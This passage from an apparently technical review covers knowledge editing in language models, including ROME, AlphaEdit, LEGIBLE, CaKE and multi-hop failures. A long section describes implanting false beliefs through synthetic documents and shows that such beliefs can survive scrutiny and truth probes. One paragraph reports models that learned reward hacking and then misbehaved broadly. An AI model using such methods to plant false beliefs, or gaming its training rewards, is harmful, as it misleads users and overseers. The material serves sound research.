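Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers work like a lookup table that takes a subject and returns its properties. The table is a matrix W, which turns an input vector (the key) into an output vector (the value). ROME edits W to change the value for one key.

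For Lena Hart, the key k is the input to W at the last token of her name, averaged over about 50 short texts that end in "Lena Hart". The researchers then search for a value v that makes "Japan" as likely as possible after "Lena Hart is a citizen of" when it replaces the block's own output. The search also penalises any change in what the model predicts after "Lena Hart is a", so that she remains a cellist. Finally, they compute the new matrix:

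W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The difference v − Wk is the gap between the desired output and the current one. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys vary in ordinary text and is used to limit the change in directions that many other keys use. The edited matrix maps the key k exactly to v and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

Within its limits, the method works very well. After an edit, GPT-J preferred the new object to the old one in 99.9% of test cases, and in 99.1% when the researchers reworded the prompt. It still preferred the right answer for 78.9% of similar subjects, compared with 83.0% before the edit. Edits also affect free text. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with the first vaccine, though the prompt contained his name. On the project's web page, Meng and colleagues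 say that knowing a fact differs from saying it because knowledge generalises across contexts. Many of the contexts that matter for inference don't name the subject.

The first step is also open to doubt. According to *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found no correlation between where a fact appears to be located and where an edit succeeds. ROME's success therefore doesn't show that it changed the place where the model stored the old fact.

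### An edit small enough to check by hand

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how an edit spreads. Let C be the identity matrix and let W = diag(2, 3), which doubles the first number of a key and triples the second. Hart's key is k = (1, 0), and the value for Japanese citizenship is v = (5, 1).

The current output is Wk = (2, 0), so the gap is (3, 1). Since kᵀk = 1, Λ is also (3, 1). Adding Λkᵀ to W gives a matrix W′ with rows (5, 0) and (1, 3).

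| Key | Output before | Output after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), Lena Hart | (2, 0) | (5, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 2.4) | (3, 3) | (1.8, 0.6) |

The shift for any key x is Λ(kᵀx), the full change multiplied by the overlap between x and Hart's key. The edit therefore spreads according to how similar the keys are, regardless of whether what they stand for is logically related. If (0.6, 0.8) is the key for another cellist with a similar name, the edit applies 60% of Hart's citizenship change to her, even though his citizenship has no bearing on hers. The phrase "the soloist on that recording" is unaffected if its key is (0, 1), even if the soloist is Hart.

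Reversal questions have the same problem. "Which cellist gave up Canadian citizenship for Japanese?" gives the object but not the subject, so the model may not compute Hart's key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so changing it in both directions takes two edits. This is consistent with ROME's near-zero scores on the reverse questions in BAKE.

AlphaEdit keeps the basic scheme but allows changes only in the null space of the keys for knowledge it should preserve, meaning the directions in which those keys have no component. In the example, if (0, 1) is the only key to preserve, the edit already satisfies this constraint. If (0.6, 0.8) had to keep its output too, no edit would be possible, because the two keys span the whole plane. A real layer has far more free directions. Shi, who compared AlphaEdit with several other methods, estimated them from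 20,000 Wikipedia articles.

The constraint protects facts about other subjects, but it doesn't help the edit change answers to questions that omit Hart's name. It also gives little protection to other facts about Hart, since they share her key. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit corrupted so many facts that should have stayed the same, while Shi found that it preserved at least 93% of facts of the same kind about other subjects.

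### Why ripples miss their targets

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, found a similar pattern across whole models. They worked with gradients. The gradient of a fact records how the probability of its answer would respond to a small change in each weight. For an edited fact x and a related fact y, with questions q and answers a, their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

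GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

It should matter because a small training step of size η that makes x more likely changes the probability of y by about η∇P_x · ∇P_y. The probability of y rises with that of x if the two gradients point the same way, and hardly changes if they are at right angles. In a single linear layer, the overlap of the two keys is a factor in this product, so the 60% in the worked example is a special case.

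The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested them on RippleEdits. The correlation between gradient similarity and how well the edits carried over to related facts reached 0.85. They found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same.

After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models still completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The edited sentence and its negation share almost all their words and had very similar gradients, so strengthening one strengthened the other. (The paper's abstract links such failures to low gradient similarity, which doesn't match the paper's own measurements for negation.) When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" again, because the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic"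 was. In a model that handles both Chinese and English, the same fact had nearly unrelated gradients in the two languages, and edits made in one rarely carried over to the other.

Qin and colleagues describe this only as a correlation. They didn't manipulate gradient similarity to test whether it causes ripple effects, and they offer no remedy. Still, the negation result is hard to reconcile with any form of inference, because a person who accepts that DiCaprio is Syrian doesn't become more likely to say that he isn't.

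### Facts that arrive too late

When a model answers directly, it passes through its layers only once, from bottom to top, before it starts to answer, so it has to take the steps of a chain in order. Suppose an edit to layer 5 changes Japan's capital to Kyoto. If the model is asked for the capital of Hart's country and doesn't identify the country as Japan until layer 15, it has already passed the layer that holds the new capital. Researchers call this "hopping too late".

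*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing* tested the idea in January 2026 by applying ROME to GPT-J at different depths, with prompts that discouraged written reasoning. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Edited layer | Rephrased question about the edited fact | Two-hop question, edited fact first | Two-hop question, edited fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
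| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

The rephrased questions are for edits to the first hop. A model needs a fact in an early layer to use it as the first hop and in a late layer to use it as the second. Nobody knows in advance which hop a question will need the fact for, so no single layer works for every question.

The first column of scores also shows that late edits don't work when the prompt is reworded. The reason is that the subject's key depends on the words before the name, and more so in higher layers. The average similarity between the keys from an original and a rephrased prompt fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. If we ignore C, the arithmetic of the worked example implies that a reworded question would get 80% of an edit at layer 5 but only half of one at layer 25.

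Edited models also tend to give the bridge entity instead of the final answer. Asked for the capital of Hart's country, such a model may just answer "Japan". When the researchers excluded the bridge entity from the output of a model edited at layer 5, its correct answers rose from 85 to 121, while the unedited model's rose only from 121 to 125. In this tally, the bridge entity was displacing nearly all the correct answers that the edited model had lost. In 46% of cases, the original answer was still among the ten most likely tokens, so ROME seems to add a stronger signal without erasing the old fact.

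The study's remedy is to write the same edit into several layers. With six copies, average accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. The gain came entirely from questions where the edited fact was the second of the two needed (3.9% to 39.8%), while accuracy on the others fell slightly. But on a separate benchmark, the share of neighbouring facts the model still got right fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its text became repetitive.

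*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* reports a failure that depends on where the edited fact falls in the chain of reasoning. PMET, a targeted editing method from the same family as ROME, scored 64.3% when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. In GPT-J's two-hop questions, information about the bridge entity, which links the two facts, peaked at layers 15–17, and information about the answer peaked at layers 21–24. The model therefore retrieves the second fact from deeper layers than it would if asked about that fact directly. The proposed method adds a second edit in those deeper layers, calculated from a two-hop sentence. Under direct answering, this raised PMET's accuracy on MQuAKE from 11.2% to 23.0%.

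### A word to say or a country to reason about

Fine-tuning can change every layer, so editing at the wrong depth can't be the whole explanation. Shi proposes another explanation in the single-author preprint that introduced LEGIBLE, a modified form of fine-tuning. On the 213 two-hop questions in which the new object was the bridge, Shi's three fine-tuned models recalled the new fact 97–100% of the time and knew 86–91% of the second facts, so they must have had both facts for at least 83% of the questions. Yet they answered only about 30% correctly, compared with 51–54% for the same chains with the original facts.

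Some wrong answers repeated the bridge entity. After an edit that moved the band The Fireballs to England, the fine-tuned model gave "England" as the head of state of the band's country. Others followed from the old fact. After an edit that moved gelato's origin to Portugal, the model still gave Rome as the capital of gelato's home country.

According to Shi, fine-tuning teaches the model to produce "Japan" as an answer. But the second step of a chain begins much earlier in the network, and for that step the model must represent the phrase "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" internally as it represents the word "Japan" when reading it. To test this, Shi recorded the original model's hidden state for the new entity in a neutral sentence ("This is about Japan") and compared it with the state at the end of this bridge phrase. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase was closer to the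 new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning.

The best evidence comes from an intervention in which Shi replaced only the hidden state of the bridge phrase with the state recorded for the new entity. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised accuracy in the edited Qwen2.5 models from 21–28% to 54–55%, slightly above the 51% that the unedited model reached with its own facts. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The repair also brought the other two models to roughly the accuracy they reached with their own facts. Evidently, the edited models could already do the second step but lacked a usable representation of the bridge entity.

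LEGIBLE trains that bridge directly by adding a term to the ordinary fine-tuning objective:

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

Here d(s) is a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and h_t(d(s)) is the edited model's hidden state at the end of that description, at a chosen layer t. The target e_t(o) is the original model's hidden state for "Japan" in the neutral sentence. Training therefore moves the hidden state for the description towards the one for the country it describes. A companion term keeps the hidden states for the same description of three other people near their original values, so that the model doesn't treat them as Japanese citizens too. The training data contain no multi-hop questions.

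With LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the 213 questions correctly, compared with 54% when it relied on its own knowledge. The other two models scored 62% and 63% with LEGIBLE, compared with 51% and 52% from their own knowledge. Qwen2.5 still scored 69% on the three quarters of questions that contained none of the trained descriptions, so familiar wording doesn't explain the gain. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real things, Llama 3 8B rose from 17% to 49%, but perfect chaining would have given about 67%.

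The ordinary scoring is lenient because it accepts any output that contains the right name. Under a stricter rule, which rejects answers that also name the bridge or the old answer, Qwen2.5 scored 50% with LEGIBLE, 35% with its own knowledge and 15% after plain fine-tuning. The ranking is the same under both rules.

### Three rival repairs

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) started from a similar diagnosis. They examined two-hop questions that unedited models got wrong despite knowing both facts. In some cases, the bridge never reached the last token of the question, where the model works out the second step, and copying the bridge's hidden state there helped. In others, the bridge arrived too weakly to trigger that step, and amplifying its hidden state helped.

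CaKE tries to repair this by fine-tuning the model on tasks that require using the new fact in a further step. Many of these tasks involve made-up, temporary features. For example, one says that Japan is green and then asks for the capital of the green country. This closely resembles the museum door example in the arbitrary-premise test, but CaKE uses it for training. A model trained this way could pass the museum test because it had practised that form of question, so we would learn less from a pass.

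On a revised version of MQuAKE's counterfactual questions, Llama 3 8B scored 57.1% with CaKE, 24.6% with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, 15.5% with ROME and 8.5% with AlphaEdit. With Llama 3 70B the gap between CaKE and LoRA was smaller: CaKE scored 63.3% and LoRA 50.2%.

Self-distillation uses the model's ability to reason from its prompt to train its own weights. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) had already edited facts this way. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, extended it to multi-hop questions. They wrap each new fact in a short background story and have the model generate questions that need the fact as a middle step. A copy of the model with the story in its prompt, the teacher, answers them. The student, which usually doesn't see the story, learns to match the teacher's answers by minimising

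D_KL(p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q))

where c is the story, q the question, r the response, and D_KL a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on updates such as the appointment of fictional people as company heads. When answering directly, the model got 93.8% of multi-hop questions right after self-distillation, against 86.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.3% after AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's low score suggests that most of these questions end in the edited fact without naming its subject, a kind that fine-tuning handles well. Questions that need two or three new facts together are a better test, and on these ordinary fine-tuning scored 36.5% and self-distillation 71.9%. Self-distillation on single-hop questions alone reached 62.5%, so most of the improvement came from learning from the teacher, and a smaller part from practice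 on multi-hop questions.

Shi ran all these methods on the same models. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are percentages, with separate figures for questions in which the new object is only the bridge.

| Method | All two-hop questions | New object is the bridge | Same kind of fact about other subjects, still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | – | 54 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 71 | 30 | 42 |
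| CaKE | 75 | 27 | 39 |
| Self-distillation | 70 | 34 | 43 |
| AlphaEdit | 19 | 53 | 98 |
| LEGIBLE | 83 | 71 | 66 |

CaKE's advantage over plain fine-tuning disappears when the answer isn't the object that the edit introduced. Shi reports that CaKE improved results only on questions whose answers were already in its training text. This is a serious objection to treating CaKE's high scores as evidence that the model has integrated the edited facts.

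AlphaEdit's strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of fine-tuning's. As the first link in a chain, its edits combine about as well as the model's own facts, 53% to 54%. Shi attributes this to AlphaEdit writing into the early blocks where the model keeps its own facts about a subject, so the bridge phrase comes to resemble the new entity through much of the network. But AlphaEdit scored 9% when only the second fact in the chain was new, and the question therefore didn't name that fact's subject. The low overall score comes mostly from the mix of questions.

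The comparison should be read with some caution, because the developer of one method ran all the others. The self-distillation test, in particular, used about five generated questions per edit and much smaller models than Gao and colleagues used. The table also shows that after a LEGIBLE edit, the model got a third of the comparable facts about other people wrong, although it had known all of them before.

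### What the prompt provides without training

A sentence in the prompt doesn't have to find a place in a lookup table. When the model reads "Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan", it computes a hidden state for each of those words at every layer. The attention term at any later token draws on all the states before it:

a_i^(l) = attn(h_1^(l−1), h_2^(l−1), …, h_i^(l−1))

Every later token can therefore attend to the fact at every layer, so the model can retrieve the country from the prompt whether it needs it at layer 5 or layer 20. A ROME edit acts at only one layer, and only when the input there resembles Hart's key.

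Attention also works by matching, but what a later token matches depends on the question. The model can therefore find the sentence through "Japan" if the question mentions Japan, or through Hart's name if the question is about her. This would explain much of the prompt's advantage on reversals. The prompt also contains the word "Japan", so the model already has the representation of a country it is reading about, which LEGIBLE has to train into a description.

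In one control experiment, Shi changed LEGIBLE's target to the state that the bridge phrase has when the new fact is in the prompt. If the prompt worked by turning "Hart's country" into "Japan" where the phrase appears in the question, this target should have done about as well as the original. It gave only 25–32%, no better than fine-tuning. Perhaps, when the fact is in the prompt, the model retrieves "Japan" at later tokens directly from the sentence that states it, so the state of the phrase in the question doesn't have to change. This is a guess from the architecture, and confirming it would require an experiment that traced the same fact through both routes.

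Attention only partly removes the limit on depth, because each further step still takes some layers. This fits the drop in ImplicitHop's scores when the prompt contained long chains.

### How much better writing could fix

Shi used LEGIBLE to write true facts into Qwen2.5-7B's weights again after the model had already learned them in pretraining. On two-hop questions whose second relation had not appeared in the training, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. Plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it from 75% to 57%. The rewriting added no information, so storage in weights can't by itself prevent facts from combining. Pretraining must have left many facts in a form that is harder to combine than it needs to be.

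That is strong evidence that the way facts are written into the weights causes the problem, at least for the difference between edited facts and a model's other stored facts. AlphaEdit nearly removes that difference when the new fact is the first link in the chain, and LEGIBLE reverses it.

The difference between stored facts and facts in the prompt looks harder to remove, because part of it comes from the order of the layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, showing it every fact singly but only some of them in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop questions during training, and otherwise stayed near chance. When a fact appears only in single-fact questions, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers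 learn only to turn it into a word. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact from the bridge, the entity that connects it to the first fact.

Shi found that the second step works, while Zhang and colleagues found that it fails. Both results can be true if the second step depends on how the model saw the second fact in training. A pretrained model has probably seen the capital of Japan in many contexts, including some that required it as a later step, while the toy model had seen the facts it failed on only in isolation. A newly edited fact is more like those isolated facts, which may be why targeted edits do so badly when the edited fact is needed for the second step.

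To fix this, Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four and ran the model's states through them twice. Facts in the lower layers then became available again once the model had the bridge, and the network answered all the types of two-hop question with the facts still in its weights. But this changes the architecture, so nobody can apply it to an existing model with a quick edit.

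The repairs also cover only a small part of what integration requires. LEGIBLE links particular descriptions of Hart's country to Japan, and all its tests run in that direction. The model writes these descriptions itself, but they cover only the relation being edited. The method does not link Japan, or the description "a cellist who changed her citizenship", back to Lena Hart.

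## Is a new fact applied in distant tasks, and does it survive challenge?

Nearly every question so far has named the relation to look up, such as Lena Hart's country of citizenship. A request to draft her contract for Toronto doesn't mention citizenship, and a user who insists that she is Canadian may lead the model to drop the new fact. Slocum and colleagues tested both kinds of situation in October 2025. Models given a persuasive prompt or fine-tuned on synthetic documents applied a new fact in tasks that never mentioned it, while models given targeted edits mostly failed to. When someone challenged the fact, the prompted model often abandoned it, but the model fine-tuned on documents usually didn't. This is the clearest case of facts in the weights doing better than facts in the prompt, although the challenges weren't equally hard for the two methods.

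### Falsehoods from the plausible to the absurd

Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They used 24 false facts, so that a judge could tell an implanted fact from what the model already knew, and sorted them by how much of that knowledge each contradicted.

| Class | Example | Stored knowledge against it |
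|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of states in January 2025 | None |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

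A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. The egregious class had nine facts, including the claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and each of the other classes had five.

The researchers put each fact into Llama 3.3 70B separately, using one of the three methods. They tested 20 candidate system prompts by showing the model full descriptions of the true world and the false world and asking which was correct. They kept the prompt that most often made it choose the false one. The 40,000 documents for each fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate. Each document began with a marker that the model read but didn't learn to produce, and the documents were mixed with ordinary web text. Without the marker and the web text, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

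### From an oven temperature to a maintenance budget

The three kinds of distant task differ in how many steps separate them from the fact. In the cake example, a program for a smart oven must include a temperature, so the new fact appears directly in the code. Safety rules for a commercial bakery depend on a consequence of the fact, that the ovens run hotter. To roughly estimate the bakery's maintenance budget, the model has to reason that hotter ovens wear out sooner and so need more repairs and replacements, which makes the budget larger.

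Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the true one, and the researchers left out answers it found ambiguous. The prompted and document-trained models generally used the new facts in all three kinds of task, though much less in practical tasks when the facts were egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit rarely used the new facts. The paper presents most of these results as charts without printed values. The scores for events after the cutoff mean little, because the unedited model also favoured the false versions. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so a world without them seemed more likely to the model.

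The published examples show what counted as using a fact. One invented finding was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a master's degree in finance should require psychology courses, the prompted and document-trained models both recommended them and cited the invented research. The edited model gave arguments for and against without mentioning the research.

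Another question was about the yearly tuition revenue of programmes that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The document-trained model estimated $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the edited model $23.4 million. The prompted model cited the invented finding as a reason for growing demand, yet its estimate was almost the same as that of the edited model, which ignored the finding. One example is weak evidence about all 24 facts, but it suggests that a judge could credit a model for mentioning a fact that did not affect its answer.

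Translating direct questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean didn't lower the scores of the prompted or document-trained models, even though the training documents were all in English. The targeted edits that Qin and colleagues tested, however, rarely carried over between English and Chinese. Difficulty transferring facts between languages therefore affects some ways of changing the weights but not all.

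Variety in the documents greatly improved performance on distant tasks but hardly affected answers to direct questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them from one to 20,000. With one prompt, the documents were only paraphrases of the description of the false world. The researchers attribute the improvement to diverse documents forcing the model to connect the fact with the rest of its knowledge.

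More varied documents are also more likely to state the consequence that a test asks about, for example that hotter ovens need more repairs. This matters less for the practical tasks, which look very different from the documents. The prompted model had only one prompt, so its success in distant tasks is probably better evidence of inference.

### Scrutiny, critique and debate

Slocum and colleagues then tried to get the models to reject the facts in three ways. In the self-scrutiny test, they told the model in a system prompt that its recent fine-tuning had taught it something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In the critique test, they showed it a text that treated the new fact as true and asked what was false in it. In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns.

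Self-scrutiny lowered the document-trained models' scores only slightly but the prompted models' scores substantially. Targeted edits also failed when challenged. When asked for a critique, document-trained models usually failed to find the falsehood, and in debate they often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the invented world.

One false fact was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, by 52% to 48%. They actually rejected it in August 2022. After the warning about false fine-tuning, the document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated it. In debate, the prompted model at first defended the false result. By the last turn it had apologised and called its account problematic, but it never gave the real outcome.

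Document training worked least well on the egregious facts. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the error in a text. In Stich's terms, such a fact is only partly integrated, because it guides one kind of task but not another.

Longer reasoning barely changed the model's belief in implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning with instructions to look for contradictions. The model changed its position partway through in at most about 10% of cases. The researchers suspect that current training for reasoning gives models no incentive to question what they already believe.

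The document-trained models might have been only pretending to believe the false facts. To test this, the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that each fact was true. It did well on direct questions, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would hurt someone, it asserted the subtle and pre-cutoff falsehoods much less often than the document-trained model did, so deliberate pretence probably doesn't explain the results for those classes. Subtler kinds of role-play remain possible, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that finding out what a model believes is essentially as hard after such training as before it.

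### What truth probes detect

A model could behave as if a fact were true while its internal states still marked the fact as false. A truth probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a mark. It takes the hidden state h that the model has computed by the end of a statement and estimates the probability that the statement is true:

p(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training on statements labelled true or false sets the probe's weights w and constant b. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to pairs of statements, such as one saying that cakes bake at 450°F (false) and one saying 350°F (true). A pair counted in favour of the implanted fact only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. Facts implanted through either the persuasive prompt or the documents usually passed this test, except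 for the most egregious ones.

The second kind of probe, called adversarial, is stricter because its training data include implanted facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 topics that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every topic. If a direction in the hidden states separated implanted falsehoods from truths in general, this procedure should have found it.

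The adversarial probe detected most of the false facts. It missed only events implanted with documents, including all of those after the cutoff and three of the five before it. In their introduction, Slocum and colleagues say that models internally represent prompted facts differently from genuine knowledge. Only the adversarial probe's results support that claim, since the standard probe classified most prompted facts as true.

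Detecting an implanted fact with an adversarial probe doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on features that distinguish the normal from the unusual. That could just reflect how the documents were written. The probe also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. This is more troubling because it suggests that the model may represent some implanted facts as suppositions.

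Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief with a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from the middle of the network into the words it makes most likely. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken" just after Qwen3-8B processed a fact in its prompt.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
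| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on documents about this fact | False | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on documents about another fact | False | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuned to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

The last row covers the method that trains a model on thousands of tagged facts so that it will accept new ones presented the same way. The original model clearly registered a false fact in its prompt as false, which seems to conflict with the standard probe's result. The two studies used different models, and one put the fact in a carefully selected prompt while the other used a bare sentence. They also measured different things, since the probe classified answers to later questions and the lens measured the model's state as it finished reading the fact. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. The lens is also a poor guide to individual facts,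 because in the model trained to accept tagged facts, a low count of falsity words didn't predict which facts would survive a challenge.

### Were the methods on equal terms?

A prompt chosen for its persuasiveness is weak evidence of what one plain sentence would do. Sutradhar and Roger's later study comes closer to testing a plain sentence. They put 80 false facts into the prompt of the original Qwen3-8B, one sentence at a time, and had a user dispute each fact twice in each of four conversations. The model held on to the fact in 0.6% of the conversations, or about two in 320. The model trained to accept tagged facts held on in 47%, and in 55% after further training that rewarded it for not naming the prompt as its source.

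The 0.6% is the share of conversations in which the model asserted the fact when the user first asked whether it was accurate and still asserted it after both rebuttals. A model that rejected the fact immediately got the same score as one that accepted it and later abandoned it under challenge, so the figure doesn't measure how often models changed their answer. It suggests that a bare false sentence rarely convinces a model of this size for long, if at all. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that pasting the description of the false world into the system prompt worked less well than their selected prompt.

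In another respect, their comparison may have been unfair to prompting. They gave models the full true or false description in several ways and measured how far each changed the answers. The description had the least effect in the system prompt, more in a user's message, especially when the user cited a study, and the most as the result of a simulated web search. For most classes, false search results misled an unedited model about as often as true ones corrected a document-trained model. The main experiment gave the prompted model its facts in the system prompt, the weakest of these methods, and the researchers didn't test whether facts from a web search would survive a debate.

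The challenges also tested the two models differently. A prompted model still has the old fact in its weights, so it can return to its old answer when told to ignore what it was taught and use common sense. Document training has at least weakened that answer. For example, if Lena Hart's new citizenship is only in the prompt, a sceptical user can get the model to say she is Canadian again. A model trained on documents about her naturalisation can fall back on that answer less easily.

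Events after the cutoff should remove this imbalance, because the model has no older version to return to. Slocum and colleagues' study can't test this reliably, because the unedited model preferred the false versions. In Sutradhar and Roger's study, such events were among the facts that even the specially trained models gave up most often. A model can therefore give up a prompted fact even when it has no conflicting version stored. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that when a model has no knowledge of an event, it attributes the fact to its context instead of treating it as its own knowledge.

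AlphaEdit's poor results may partly reflect the format of the edits, because the researchers had to cut each narrative into single clauses before editing it in. A short clause such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" did not identify the amendment. A longer one mixed extra words into the model's internal representation of the subject, which the edit uses as its key. Slocum and colleagues say they tried many ways of writing the clauses and used the best. In a test on a smaller model, raising the number of rewrites from two to 100 did not consistently improve the results.

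This is good evidence that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a long narrative. But AlphaEdit was designed for the sort of fact that a change to Hart's citizenship is, and Shi found that a model could use such an edit as the first step in a chain of reasoning about as well as it could use its own knowledge. None of these studies tested single-fact edits on contracts, visa forms or budgets.

### When a model ought to give way

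Every fact in the robustness tests was false, so a model that gave one up after hearing good evidence behaved sensibly. But the evidence was not always good. In the Kansas debate, the prompted model gave way to a poor argument. Its opponent argued mainly that a campaign for "reasonable restrictions" would hardly have led straight to a ban on abortion after six weeks, but a campaign can win the vote and then deliver more than it promised. In Sutradhar and Roger's conversations, the user offered no evidence beyond a claim to have checked reliable sources. Giving way to so little evidence looks more like deference, unless the challenge prompted the model to draw on its stored knowledge, which did contain good evidence against the fact.

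Document-trained models made the opposite mistake and kept an implanted fact when the researchers pointed out real facts that contradicted it. They often explained the conflict away by saying that the matter needed a nuanced understanding. A full account of the truth from a web search reduced their belief substantially. But false search results had a similarly strong effect on the unedited model, so Slocum and colleagues attribute the reduction mostly to a general tendency to follow authoritative text in the context.

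A fact can be hard to dislodge even when the model had no good reason to accept it. In one experiment, every training document began with a notice saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Some notices even listed the errors. The models could recognise such documents as untrustworthy when asked, yet the notices reduced belief only in the egregious facts. A person who read thousands of articles labelled as fabrications would probably not believe them. Training on conversations in which a system prompt told the model to pretend that the facts were true did prevent belief.

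### Plausibility and side effects

The unedited model's probabilities partly predict which facts will be hard to implant. Slocum and colleagues measured how likely the model was to choose the false answer before training, and found that this likelihood correlated with belief on five later tests, at 0.39 to 0.64. Models usually came to believe plausible facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious facts kept increasing with more. Adding the false system prompt to a document-trained model slightly increased belief in some plausible facts but significantly reduced belief in egregious ones, perhaps because stating an absurd claim openly leads the model to examine it.

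Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar limit in a harder setting. Models that learn to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in their training tasks to get a high score, can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. To try to stop the misbehaviour from spreading, the researchers first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models described reward hacking favourably, but they still misbehaved broadly after learning to do it. Presenting reward hacking as acceptable in the prompts while models were learning to do it did prevent the spread.

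Jose and Stastny conclude that training on synthetic documents can predictably shape later learning when the documents add a new association, but works less well when they must override an old one. This challenges the idea that document-trained beliefs are always deep, since what the models said in favour of reward hacking didn't determine what they learned next. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs, and whether conduct is acceptable is a question of values.

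Document training can also affect beliefs that have nothing to do with the new fact. Sutradhar and Roger took 25 models, each trained on documents about one false fact, and asked whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The average probability given to these inventions was 0.8% for the original model, 34% for the document-trained models and 12% for the model trained to accept tagged facts. The document-trained models didn't lose confidence in real things, and they still classed most famous fictions, such as Hogwarts, as fictional. But holistic integration requires unrelated beliefs to stay the same, and by that standard training on a single fact did some damage.

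## When does a fact in the context stay unused?

A model can fail to use a fact in its prompt even when nobody disputes the fact. Researchers have produced this failure under five conditions: the fact contradicts the model's stored knowledge, the question doesn't name the fact's subject, the prompt implies a structure without stating it, the model has had too little training, or a long prompt contains many other facts. Stronger models have largely overcome the last two, at least at the prompt lengths tested. Contradictions and unstated structures still caused errors in the best models tested, and writing out the reasoning helped less reliably than it does when the facts are in the weights.

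### Premises that contradict stored knowledge

To work out where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy, a model has to set aside one stored fact, that Paris is in France, and still rely on another, that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested whether models can do both. In each prompt, they told the model to assume one causal link and then asked whether one event causes another. The questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would score 50%.

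| Assumed link | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
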